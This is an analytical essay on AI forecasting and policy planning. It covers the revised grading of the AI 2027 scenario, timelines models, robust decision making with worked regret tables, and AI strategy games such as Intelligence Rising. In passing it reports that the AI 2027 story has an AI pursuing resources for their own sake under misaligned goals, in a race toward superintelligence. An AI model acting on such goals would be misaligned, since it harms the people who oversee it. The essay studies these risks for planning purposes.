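In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to about 75 per cent. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The authors had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the missed coding score, which may explain some of the change. The update also lists some clear failures. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. American companies' security was worse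 than in the scenario. The largest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it.

METR's November report on Anthropic then changed the authors' assessment again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Yet in the first grading, AI's effect on research had been one of the scenario's worst categories, with a score of 17 per cent. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the score was so low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start.

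So within a year the same prediction went from far behind schedule to ahead of it, largely because of one heavily redacted report. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much". The claim that the prediction is ahead of schedule would be much stronger with a second measurement, preferably at another company.

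Outsiders have tested parts of the scenario, with less favourable results. Naam compared it with OpenAI's internal data and found that the length of research task agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. An earlier post, *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule*, reached the conclusion in its title, though a commenter warned that OSWorld, a test of how well AI operates a computer, probably has serious grading problems.

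Forecasters usually underestimated AI progress over this period. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures, but it may still have been a better guide than the typical forecast.

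Accurate predictions for 2025 are also weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about what the scores mean. The most important claims in *AI 2027*, about what the AI wants, are the hardest to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

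### The earlier attempt

Kokotajlo had used the method before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 looks like", a single timeline of the next five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it correctly predicted the rise of chatbots, models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power when a model answers, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

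Some of its other predictions were wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo expected the export controls in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is not a neutral judge because he worked on the sequel, AI 2027, but anyone can check these dates.

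The 2021 scenario's success is good evidence that a careful writer can sometimes predict the general course of five years of AI progress. It is weaker evidence for the method, because people remember this scenario and have forgotten others that did less well. The scenario also stopped at 2026, before the stage where AI does most of the research, so its success is not a test of the kind of claim *AI 2027* depends on.

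### Ten steps at 80 per cent

Every event an author adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent. Yet added detail can easily make a scenario seem more likely to readers, because a detailed scenario is easier to imagine than a vague one.

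That 10.7 per cent path can still be the most likely one. If each step has only two outcomes, there are 1,024 possible paths, and the next most likely ones have a probability of 2.7 per cent each. There are ten of those, so the scenario is more likely to get exactly one step wrong (27 per cent) than to get every step right.

Lifland accepts the arithmetic. He puts the probability that AI would have the goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. In the story, the AI pursues things that are useful for almost any aim, such as resources, for their own sake. The authors are equally frank in their notes about smaller details. For example, they chose a particular type of government contract "for the sake of concreteness" and were not at all confident that it was the most likely one.

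His defence is that the authors tried to get the most important points right and filled in the rest. If OpenBrain gets its money through a different contract, nothing else in the story changes. If the argument depends on only three of the ten steps, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, however many of the others fail. This is a fair answer, but readers need to know which steps the authors consider essential, and the story does not mark them.

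Lifland also argues that avoiding unlikely events would make a story less realistic. If something dramatic has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time. Yet over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 per cent. He now thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, although critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

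Detail also gives critics specific claims to reject. *My AI Predictions for 2027* responds with dated predictions of its own, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. METR's report already casts doubt on that prediction. The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk, argues that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that the inertia of the real world will delay sweeping social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. His objection applies more to the later chapters, in which robots build factories that build more robots, than to automated AI research, which takes place largely inside one company.

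### The quarrel over the timelines model

The most technical criticism concerns the model used to estimate the dates. A reader named Peter Johnson found problems with it, and the blogger titotal later published a long critique. Lifland says the team changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, but he rejects the argument that such exercises have little value.

The AI 2027 forecast depends heavily on whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, which the data cannot yet test. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would have grown about 1,000-fold by then. After the first year, though, the horizon would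 have grown about tenfold in the first case and eightfold in the second, a difference well within the measurement error.

*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a rebuilt version of the team's earlier model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, in large part because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

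By August the authors themselves said that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they gave most weight instead to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, uplift after t months is 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d), where u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time of the part above 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

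This is easier to follow than the old model, but estimates of today's uplift differ. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks understated the effect, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, while starting from 4 and using the 3.5-month doubling time the authors derive from staff surveys moves it to spring 2027.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

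The Centre for Future Generations decided not to give its scenarios likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and study the decisions leading to it, rather than argue about which was most probable. But its staff had already made a judgement about probability when they removed combinations they found implausible, and they did not say how implausible a combination had to be for them to remove it.

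Forecasters reply that officials cannot decide how to spend money using scenarios without probabilities. Suppose the ministry could pay 10 million euros for an emergency team that would save 50 million if an automated coder arrived by January 2030, and nothing otherwise. The team is worth its cost if the chance of that arrival is above 20 per cent. Even if officials decline to name a figure, they still have to choose whether to pay, and their choice treats the chance as either above or below 20 per cent.

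The forecasters are right about this, but their numbers are not very stable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the same starting model to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Lifland's median was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Their 90th percentiles ran from April 2030 to October 2070. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. After that report, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, still puts the chance below 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

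Still, the authors could see how badly the report fitted their model because they had written down the 4 per cent. Scenarios without probabilities do not allow this check, so their authors have fewer chances to learn from events.

Much of the dispute disappears if planners attach probabilities to broad questions instead of stories. The chance that "Plateau" or *AI 2027* comes true in every detail is close to zero, so estimating it doesn't help planners. Planners also can't divide 100 per cent among the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, because the set deliberately leaves out some futures. But they can estimate how likely AI is to reach a certain level of impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panellists give the chance that AI in 2040 will reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking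 of how much technologies change the world.

Planners also need to know what a probability assumes. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so they don't predict what will actually happen. This helps a ministry deciding whether to slow AI down, for the same reason that GO-Science left British policy out of its scenarios.

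Forecasters may not need to agree once the decision and the condition are both stated. In August, all three of the project's forecasters gave at least a 50 per cent chance of an automated coder by the end of January 2030, so all three would have funded the emergency team, even though their later dates were 40 years apart. If the team had cost 35 million euros, the threshold would have been 70 per cent, and Kokotajlo would have funded it but Lifland would not. Before relying on even the first result, the ministry should ask forecasters from outside the project, whose estimates may well fall below the 20 per cent threshold.

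## How is a strategy tested against many possible futures?

The ministry's decision on the emergency team depended only on whether an automated coder would arrive by January 2030. The ministry's licence depends on several uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how many developers there are and how honest they are about their models. No forecaster can give a reliable probability for every combination. Planners can instead start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail, either on paper or by using a computer to run the plan through thousands of possible futures.

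### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the American army, which had to revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners begin with a written plan and list its load-bearing assumptions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical study of planning under deep uncertainty, describes these as assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false. The planners then ask which of these assumptions could prove false during the plan's lifetime.

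Suppose the ministry decides to test models regularly and require licences only once a model reaches a set level of hacking skill. This plan assumes that the ministry has the legal power to issue licences. If parliament has already granted that power, the assumption is load-bearing but fairly safe. Other assumptions are more vulnerable. For each of these, the planners add a signpost, a shaping action to make failure less likely, and a hedge in case the assumption fails anyway.

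| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers submit their best models for testing. | A whistle-blower reports a stronger model. | Protect whistle-blowers and fine developers for concealment. | Draft an emergency power to license without a test result. |
| The permit office can open within three months of the trigger. | A rehearsal takes six months. | Recruit and train inspectors now. | Allow a temporary halt to releases until the office is ready. |
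| The most dangerous models come from developers that the ministry can regulate. | A foreign open model matches the best domestic ones. | Negotiate common rules with other governments. | Improve the defences of hospitals and power stations. |

Hedges cost money even when the assumption holds, so the ministry has to choose among them. Assumption-based planning helps little with that choice because it shows where a plan could break, but not how badly it would fail or whether another plan would do better. It can also miss failures that happen only when two assumptions are slightly wrong at the same time.

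### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) uses a computer to look for such combinations. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, not a prediction, and work out which futures matter to its success. The process has four steps:

1. Officials and other people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, the available strategies and the main uncertainties. Analysts build or borrow a computer model that connects them.
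2. The analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. Officials compare the strategies' strengths and weaknesses, revise the strategies and repeat the process until they settle on one.

In the second step, analysts rarely run every possible future. If the ministry had five uncertain inputs and tried ten values of each, it would have to test each strategy against 100,000 combinations. A sample spread across the full range of each input is usually enough to show in which futures a strategy does badly.

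RDM analysts often compare strategies by regret, which Shell's planners had estimated roughly with their phantom scenarios. The regret of a strategy in a given future is the best result that any available strategy achieves there, minus the strategy's own result. If u(s, f) is the score of strategy s in future f, then:

regret(s, f) = max over all available strategies s′ of u(s′, f) − u(s, f)

A regret of zero means no available strategy would have done better. The 2003 RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM's developers don't seem to specify how small is small enough, so the ministry would have to decide that itself.

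### A worked example

In this invented example, the ministry compares three strategies in four futures. Higher scores are better, and the figures in brackets are regrets.

| Strategy | Plateau | Fast and concentrated | Fast and open | Gradual, with serious misuse | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 90 (0) | 20 (50) | 30 (15) | 50 (15) | 50 |
| Immediate licensing | 55 (35) | 70 (0) | 40 (5) | 65 (0) | 35 |
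| Monitoring, with licensing on a trigger | 75 (15) | 65 (5) | 45 (0) | 65 (0) | 15 |

Light regulation is best if progress plateaus, because licences would then cost a lot and prevent little. But if progress is fast and one developer dominates, light regulation scores 20, while the best strategy scores 70. Immediate licensing does poorly if progress plateaus. The trigger policy is best, or joint best, in only two of the four futures, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best strategy, so it has the lowest maximum regret.

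The ministry can also ask how confident it would need to be in a plateau to prefer light regulation. Let p be the probability of a plateau, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected scores are:

- light regulation: 90p + 33.3(1 − p)
- trigger policy: 75p + 58.3(1 − p)

Light regulation does better than the trigger policy when 15p is greater than 25(1 − p), or when p, the chance of a plateau, is above 62.5 per cent. Officials who put that chance at 20 per cent and those who put it at 50 per cent can therefore both support the trigger policy. An official who is 80 per cent sure of a plateau has a good reason to disagree, but the maximum regret does not depend on how likely a plateau is.

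### Adding a fifth future

All four futures assume that the monitoring works. In a fifth, developers hide what their models can do and the trigger never fires. Light regulation scores 10 in this future, immediate licensing 60 and the trigger policy 15.

| Strategy | Regret in the fifth future | Maximum regret over four futures | Maximum regret over five futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
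| Immediate licensing | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Monitoring, with licensing on a trigger | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Immediate licensing now has the lowest maximum regret, although none of the original scores has changed. A strategy is robust only across the futures included in the test. Running thousands of variations on the first four futures would not have revealed the problem, because developers tell the truth in all of them.

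Even an unlikely fifth future can change the decision. Suppose its probability is q and the other four futures share the remaining probability equally. Immediate licensing scores 45 points more than the trigger policy in the fifth future, where developers hide their models' capabilities. Across the other four, it averages 57.5 and the trigger policy 62.5, a difference of 5 points. Licensing therefore has the higher expected score when q is above 10 per cent.

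The ministry could accept immediate licensing, or it could follow RDM's advice and use the failure to design a better policy. It might keep the trigger and send inspectors to developers' offices. Suppose the inspectors lower the score by 5 points in each of the original futures but uncover enough concealment to raise it from 15 to 50 in the fifth. The revised policy then scores 70, 60, 40, 60 and 50, and its maximum regret is 20, the lowest of any strategy. If the inspectors were easy to fool and the score in the fifth future were only 25, the maximum regret would be 35, the same as for immediate licensing. The next question for officials is therefore how often inspectors find what a developer is hiding.

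### Scenario discovery

Officials can find a strategy's weak points by reading a table when there are five futures, but they need a program to find them when there are a thousand. RDM analysts call this step scenario discovery.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ministry runs the trigger policy through 1,000 simulated futures and it fails in 200. One common program, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every future and has one dimension for each uncertain input, such as how fast capabilities grow or how long testers take to notice a dangerous one. The program repeatedly cuts a slice from one side of the box, chosen so that failures make up a larger share of the futures that remain. It is called "patient" because each cut removes only a small percentage of the futures.

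Two measures describe the result. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. At the start, coverage is 100 per cent and density is 20 per cent. Suppose that the program arrives at a box of 180 futures, 150 of them failures:

- coverage = 150 / 200 = 75 per cent
- density = 150 / 180 = 83 per cent

The sides of the box give officials a short description of the danger, for example "capabilities double in less than five months and testers take more than six months to notice". Writers can turn this into a story. Here the scenario comes from the conditions under which a particular policy fails, whereas the planners at the Centre for Future Generations chose their scenarios by judging which combinations of drivers mattered.

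Raising density tends to lower coverage. If the program kept peeling until the box held 100 futures, 95 of them failures, density would rise to 95 per cent. But coverage would fall below 48 per cent, so the description would miss more than half of the failures. Another method divides the whole space into separate regions. It often does better on both measures, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), but researchers have generally found the peeling method more useful for policy analysis.

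These percentages are not forecasts, because analysts chose the simulated futures to cover a wide range, not in proportion to their likelihood. The policy fails in 20 per cent of them, but it would have failed in a larger share if analysts had included more futures with slow testers.

### A water plan in California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California, planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. It did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND used RDM to help the agency test the plan.

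Lempert and colleagues report that the RAND team ran the plan through 200 cases that differed in future climate, the cost of imported water, how well the agency carried out its plan and other conditions. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

The team had varied six factors, but only three explained the high costs, and only when they occurred together. Rain and snowfall had to drop by 10 per cent or more, the share reaching underground reserves had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to reduce water imports more than expected. Otherwise the plan should do reasonably well.

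The team then tested adaptive versions, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set threshold. Adding these reviews to the same early investments cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded water recycling and stored more water from wet years. That plan failed in 25 cases, so nearly all the improvement came from checking and responding rather than from the additional early investment.

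RAND says the analysis helped to build support for the new plan, even among customers who doubted climate change. They did not have to agree on how likely a drier climate was, only that the plan should cope with one. But the account comes from the team that did the work, and the failures it counts are simulated. It does not show that the agency's customers have paid less for water. The results also depend on managers acting at each five-year review. A ministry that adopts a trigger similarly assumes that its successors will act on it.

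### Is it rational to aim for "good enough"?

RDM's developers recommend choosing the strategy that does acceptably well over the widest range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether it is rational.

There is little evidence that robust decision making (RDM) works in practice, because the method is young and planners use it for policies whose effects take decades to appear. Traditional methods have often failed under deep uncertainty, but that does not show that RDM is better than the other alternatives. The case for its decision rule therefore depends on whether the rule makes sense in theory.

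Robust satisficing is like polling a committee whose members each hold a different set of probabilities that the evidence allows, and judging a plan by how many members find it acceptable. Following a single best guess seems unwise, because a plan that is best by one member's probabilities may be disastrous by most of the others'. But a rule that considers only the worst case gives the most pessimistic member too much power. The worked example used maximum regrets rather than a count of this kind, which is why a single new future could reverse the result.

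The problem with counting the committee's members is that it requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Treating the ministry experts' two figures for a disaster, 0.5 and 10 per cent, as equally likely to be right gives an average of 5.25 per cent, the kind of single figure that RDM was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that if the evidence is vague, perhaps no exact probability is right. The committee's members would then not be rival candidates for the truth, and counting them would not amount to assigning probabilities.

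They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it is much weaker where analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM. Exactly one future will happen, so saying that a policy is better because it fails in 200 futures out of 1,000 instead of 300 looks very much like giving each future a probability of one in 1,000. Such counts can still be useful, because analysts can repeat them with different weights and report whether the ranking of the policies changes.

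Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy with voting to argue that a strategy should be acceptable in many futures rather than the best in as many as possible. Suppose 60 per cent of a committee prefers a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefers a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent of the vote, and the tax alone wins. This does not happen if members can vote for every policy they find acceptable. The choice of strategy should likewise not depend on how a ministry divides a policy into versions, since it can create as many as it likes.

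Regret brings the problem back, because it depends on which strategies are on the list, and adding a poor one can change how the others rank. In the example with five futures and three strategies, immediate licensing had the lowest maximum regret, at 35. A fourth strategy, a ban on publishing model weights, might score 95 in the fast and open future and no more than 30 in any other. Its maximum regret would be at least 60, so nobody would choose it. But adding it would raise the best available score in the fast and open future from 45 to 95. The maximum regret of immediate licensing would then rise to 55 and that of the trigger policy to 50, putting the trigger policy first.

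Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. If the ministry requires a score of at least 40, immediate licensing passes in all five futures and the trigger policy in four, whether or not the ban is on the list. They think a fixed threshold also suits catastrophes better. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

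A fixed threshold has its own problems. Raising it from 40 to 45 would leave licensing and the trigger policy tied at four futures each. A fixed threshold could also let the ministry choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a minimum requirement and using other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it. They don't reach a firm verdict on robust satisficing, partly because other voting systems, which use no threshold, might give an even better rule.

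### What exists for AI

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI policy. The closest large simulation is in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). It covers three harms that generative AI could cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

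Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as requiring publishers to be open about their use of AI. There were 31 measures against political manipulation, and a government could adopt or reject each one, which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. For each harm, the researchers used three short stories set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote the stories as if a chosen set of measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings from the public, then scored how severe and widespread the harm was in both versions.

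The researchers scored each set of measures as F = αM − βC + γD, where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is public support. A policymaker can set the weights α, β and γ. The researchers then searched for high-scoring sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates. With equal weights, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures. When the reduction in harm had the largest weight, it selected many more.

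Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure how much harm people think a policy would prevent, not how much it would actually prevent. They also rated the costs themselves, and agreed only moderately with one another. RDM tests a few policies against very many futures, but this study searches billions of policies against only three stories per harm, so a set of measures could score well because it suits those stories. The method would test robustness better if the researchers ran the most promising policies through hundreds of different stories, including some in which companies evade the rules.

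Most other work on robust AI strategy consists of proposals. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions, and that researchers should compare strategies for reducing existential risk across several scenarios. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on one forecast of progress up to 2030. It proposes that they track capabilities, apply controls when certain conditions are met and keep revising their rules.

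In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They do not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. The strategy is meant to be robust, but to find out whether it is, analysts would have to test its measures in different futures, perhaps starting with the eight that Pavel and colleagues described for RAND.

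Politicians may be ready for this kind of analysis. At a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and outside experts broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could pose serious economic and security risks, even though its timing is uncertain and the concept of AGI is disputed. They did not need a shared forecast to agree that preparation was necessary, but choosing between particular preparations is harder.

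### Can planners use a simulation that nobody trusts?

One objection to using RDM for AI is that no trusted simulation of AI's social effects exists. A water agency can check its model against decades of rainfall and demand records, but there are no such records for automated AI research or for a government's response to a rogue model, so the results might be wrong however many times the simulation is run.

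Exploratory modellers reply that the objection misunderstands the simulation's purpose, which is to examine the consequences of assumptions, not to predict. Lempert and colleagues say that RDM treats a model as a way of "mapping assumptions to consequences". If the ministry assumes that tests lag six months behind capabilities, the model shows what follows for its trigger, and officials can learn from this without believing that the lag will be six months.

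Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, says that predictive models fail just when planners need them most, as Wack said of forecasts. Modellers may then add detail in the hope of improving the forecast, for example by separating wheat from rye and buckwheat when forecasting Ukraine's harvest. But as a model grows, fewer people understand it, and its original assumptions become harder to see. A simple model that officials can question may therefore be more useful to the ministry than an elaborate one.

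RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how this can work when the main uncertainty is political. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew the scheme and wanted to know if it would cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners. RAND's analysts could not predict this, so they varied compensation from zero to 100 per cent, along with 16 other uncertain factors.

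The outcome depended most on how likely an attack with losses above $40 billion was and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The scheme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that it would be costly only because they assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. Congress renewed the scheme. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though other considerations may have decided the vote.

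The reply is convincing when analysts know which factors matter and are unsure only of their size, but weaker when they may have left a factor out. The insurance study could include Congress's generosity because someone had thought of it. In a study of carbon taxes and subsidies that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert selected 1,611 futures, varied the five factors that mattered most, then searched the other factors for counterexamples. That search could find a neglected combination of factors, but not a factor missing from the model. Similarly, if developers always report honestly in a model of AI policy, the ministry could not use it to test a strategy against dishonest reporting, however many times it ran the model.

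Simulated failures are therefore easier to assess than simulated successes. If the trigger policy fails in a run because testers are slow, officials can judge whether each step is plausible, even if they distrust the model as a whole. If the policy never fails, they cannot tell whether it is sound or the modellers overlooked something that would break it. The ministry could reduce the risk of such an oversight by using several models built on different assumptions and asking opponents of the policy to design at least one.

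## How do strategy games about AI competition work, and what have they shown?

In a strategy game, people decide what developers do, whereas in a computer simulation of the ministry's licence, developers do only what the modellers thought of. In Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and other universities, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI, and choose whether to cooperate, cheat or hold back.

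### A session of Intelligence Rising

The usual four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (which owns Google) and the Chinese internet company Tencent. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, each team had two players. The government teams had a president and a defence chief, and the company teams had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory.

According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, a session has four to six rounds of about half an hour. In each round a team takes two actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or buying influence abroad. Only one of the two can be secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) adds that teams commit to their actions before they know the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Because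 each team has only two actions, a government that uses them on an export ban and a recruitment drive has none left for a treaty that round.

Each team also has AI "talent", meaning researchers, and must assign all of it every round. Research follows a technology tree, in which a team must develop earlier technologies before starting on later ones. A general language model comes near the beginning. A team that publishes a paper on it gains one unit of talent. The team can also turn the model into a text-completion product, which adds one to its budget, or into automated propaganda, which adds one to its soft power.

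The facilitator determines whether a research project succeeds by rolling one six-sided die for each unit of talent on it, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If the project needs only one success, its probability of succeeding with n units is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for one unit and 87 per cent for five. The facilitator also rolls dice for the teams' other actions, then tells the players how the world has changed.

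A team can win by safely developing a "transformative" technology, which means either AGI or comprehensive AI services (a large collection of specialised systems that together do what AGI would). A team can also win by getting three points ahead of everyone else in military power, soft power, cyber power or budget, and keeping that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology without adequate safety measures.

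### From free play to rules

The game's designers date it to 2018, though it grew out of an exercise that Shahar Avin and two Oxford researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried in July 2017. At first the game had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers.

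Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely in reality. One game in Cambridge, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income. AGI reportedly existed, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

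The designers ran more than 30 of these events, each with 3 to 70 people. The games covered many subjects, from espionage to religion, but it was hard to find patterns across them because each had different roles and a different story. The designers introduced the fixed teams and the technology tree at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. They held a second workshop in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April.

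The rules made the sessions easier to compare. They also meant that the designers decided many things in advance that a facilitator would otherwise have decided during the game, such as which technologies exist, which ones lead to AGI and how much propaganda is worth.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement held structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, asking what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views.

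Most of the players would not make these decisions in reality. According to the players' briefing, they were chosen for their background in developing or regulating AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. In the early structured games, many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does day to day.

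The facilitators' main conclusion was that races to develop AI are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Companies and their governments wanted different things, which made coordination harder even within one country. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, perhaps because rivals could catch up by stealing the leader's technology. Unexpected crises could also completely change the course of a game.

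Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and the researchers present its use for exploring the future as a secondary benefit. The 43-game study covers only what facilitators learned, and the team is evaluating the effects on players separately. Games this short often simplify situations that would take a full-scale war game, with months of preparation and several days of play, to represent in detail. For example, supply chains and cyberattacks often come up, but players have no time to examine them closely.

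The facilitators had watched more games than anyone else, so they were well placed to notice what recurred. But they had also decided the outcomes of many moves, and some of the game's designers co-wrote the study. If a facilitator believes that secret projects usually leak, such projects will tend to leak in that facilitator's games, and after 15 games the belief will seem well supported.

### Tsunami and the world after AGI

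In Intelligence Rising, a team that safely develops AGI has won, so players have little reason to explore what states would do with it. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence designed a game called Tsunami that includes this later stage. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) explains that it explores how both the development and the deployment of AGI could change relations between states. Players face the decisions of national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. (The centre's crisis simulations, which RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes, are a separate series.)

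The change of subject makes the designers' job harder. The makers of Intelligence Rising could base the early part of their technology tree on systems that existed or soon would. Nobody has seen a country deploy AGI, which RAND defines here as AI that matches human capabilities in most, if not all, domains. The designers must therefore decide how much AGI adds to an economy or an army, and the numbers they choose will affect how boldly the players behave.

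RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave and about how to design such games. The design lessons are easier to establish. If players in three sessions ignore the economy because the military rules take up all their time, the designers can be fairly sure that the game needs changing. It is harder to interpret threats of war in those sessions, because they may reflect how nations would behave or may be another result of the military rules. RAND's stated aim of beginning to illuminate the forces at work is suitably modest.

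### Rules, players or the world?

Games of Intelligence Rising can show how people behave in an AI race, but not that there will be one, because a race is one of the game's premises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that it deals specifically with conditions resembling a race between at least four governments or companies, and the briefing tells players that they win by getting ahead. Press coverage has sometimes claimed more for the game, as when Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that it "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

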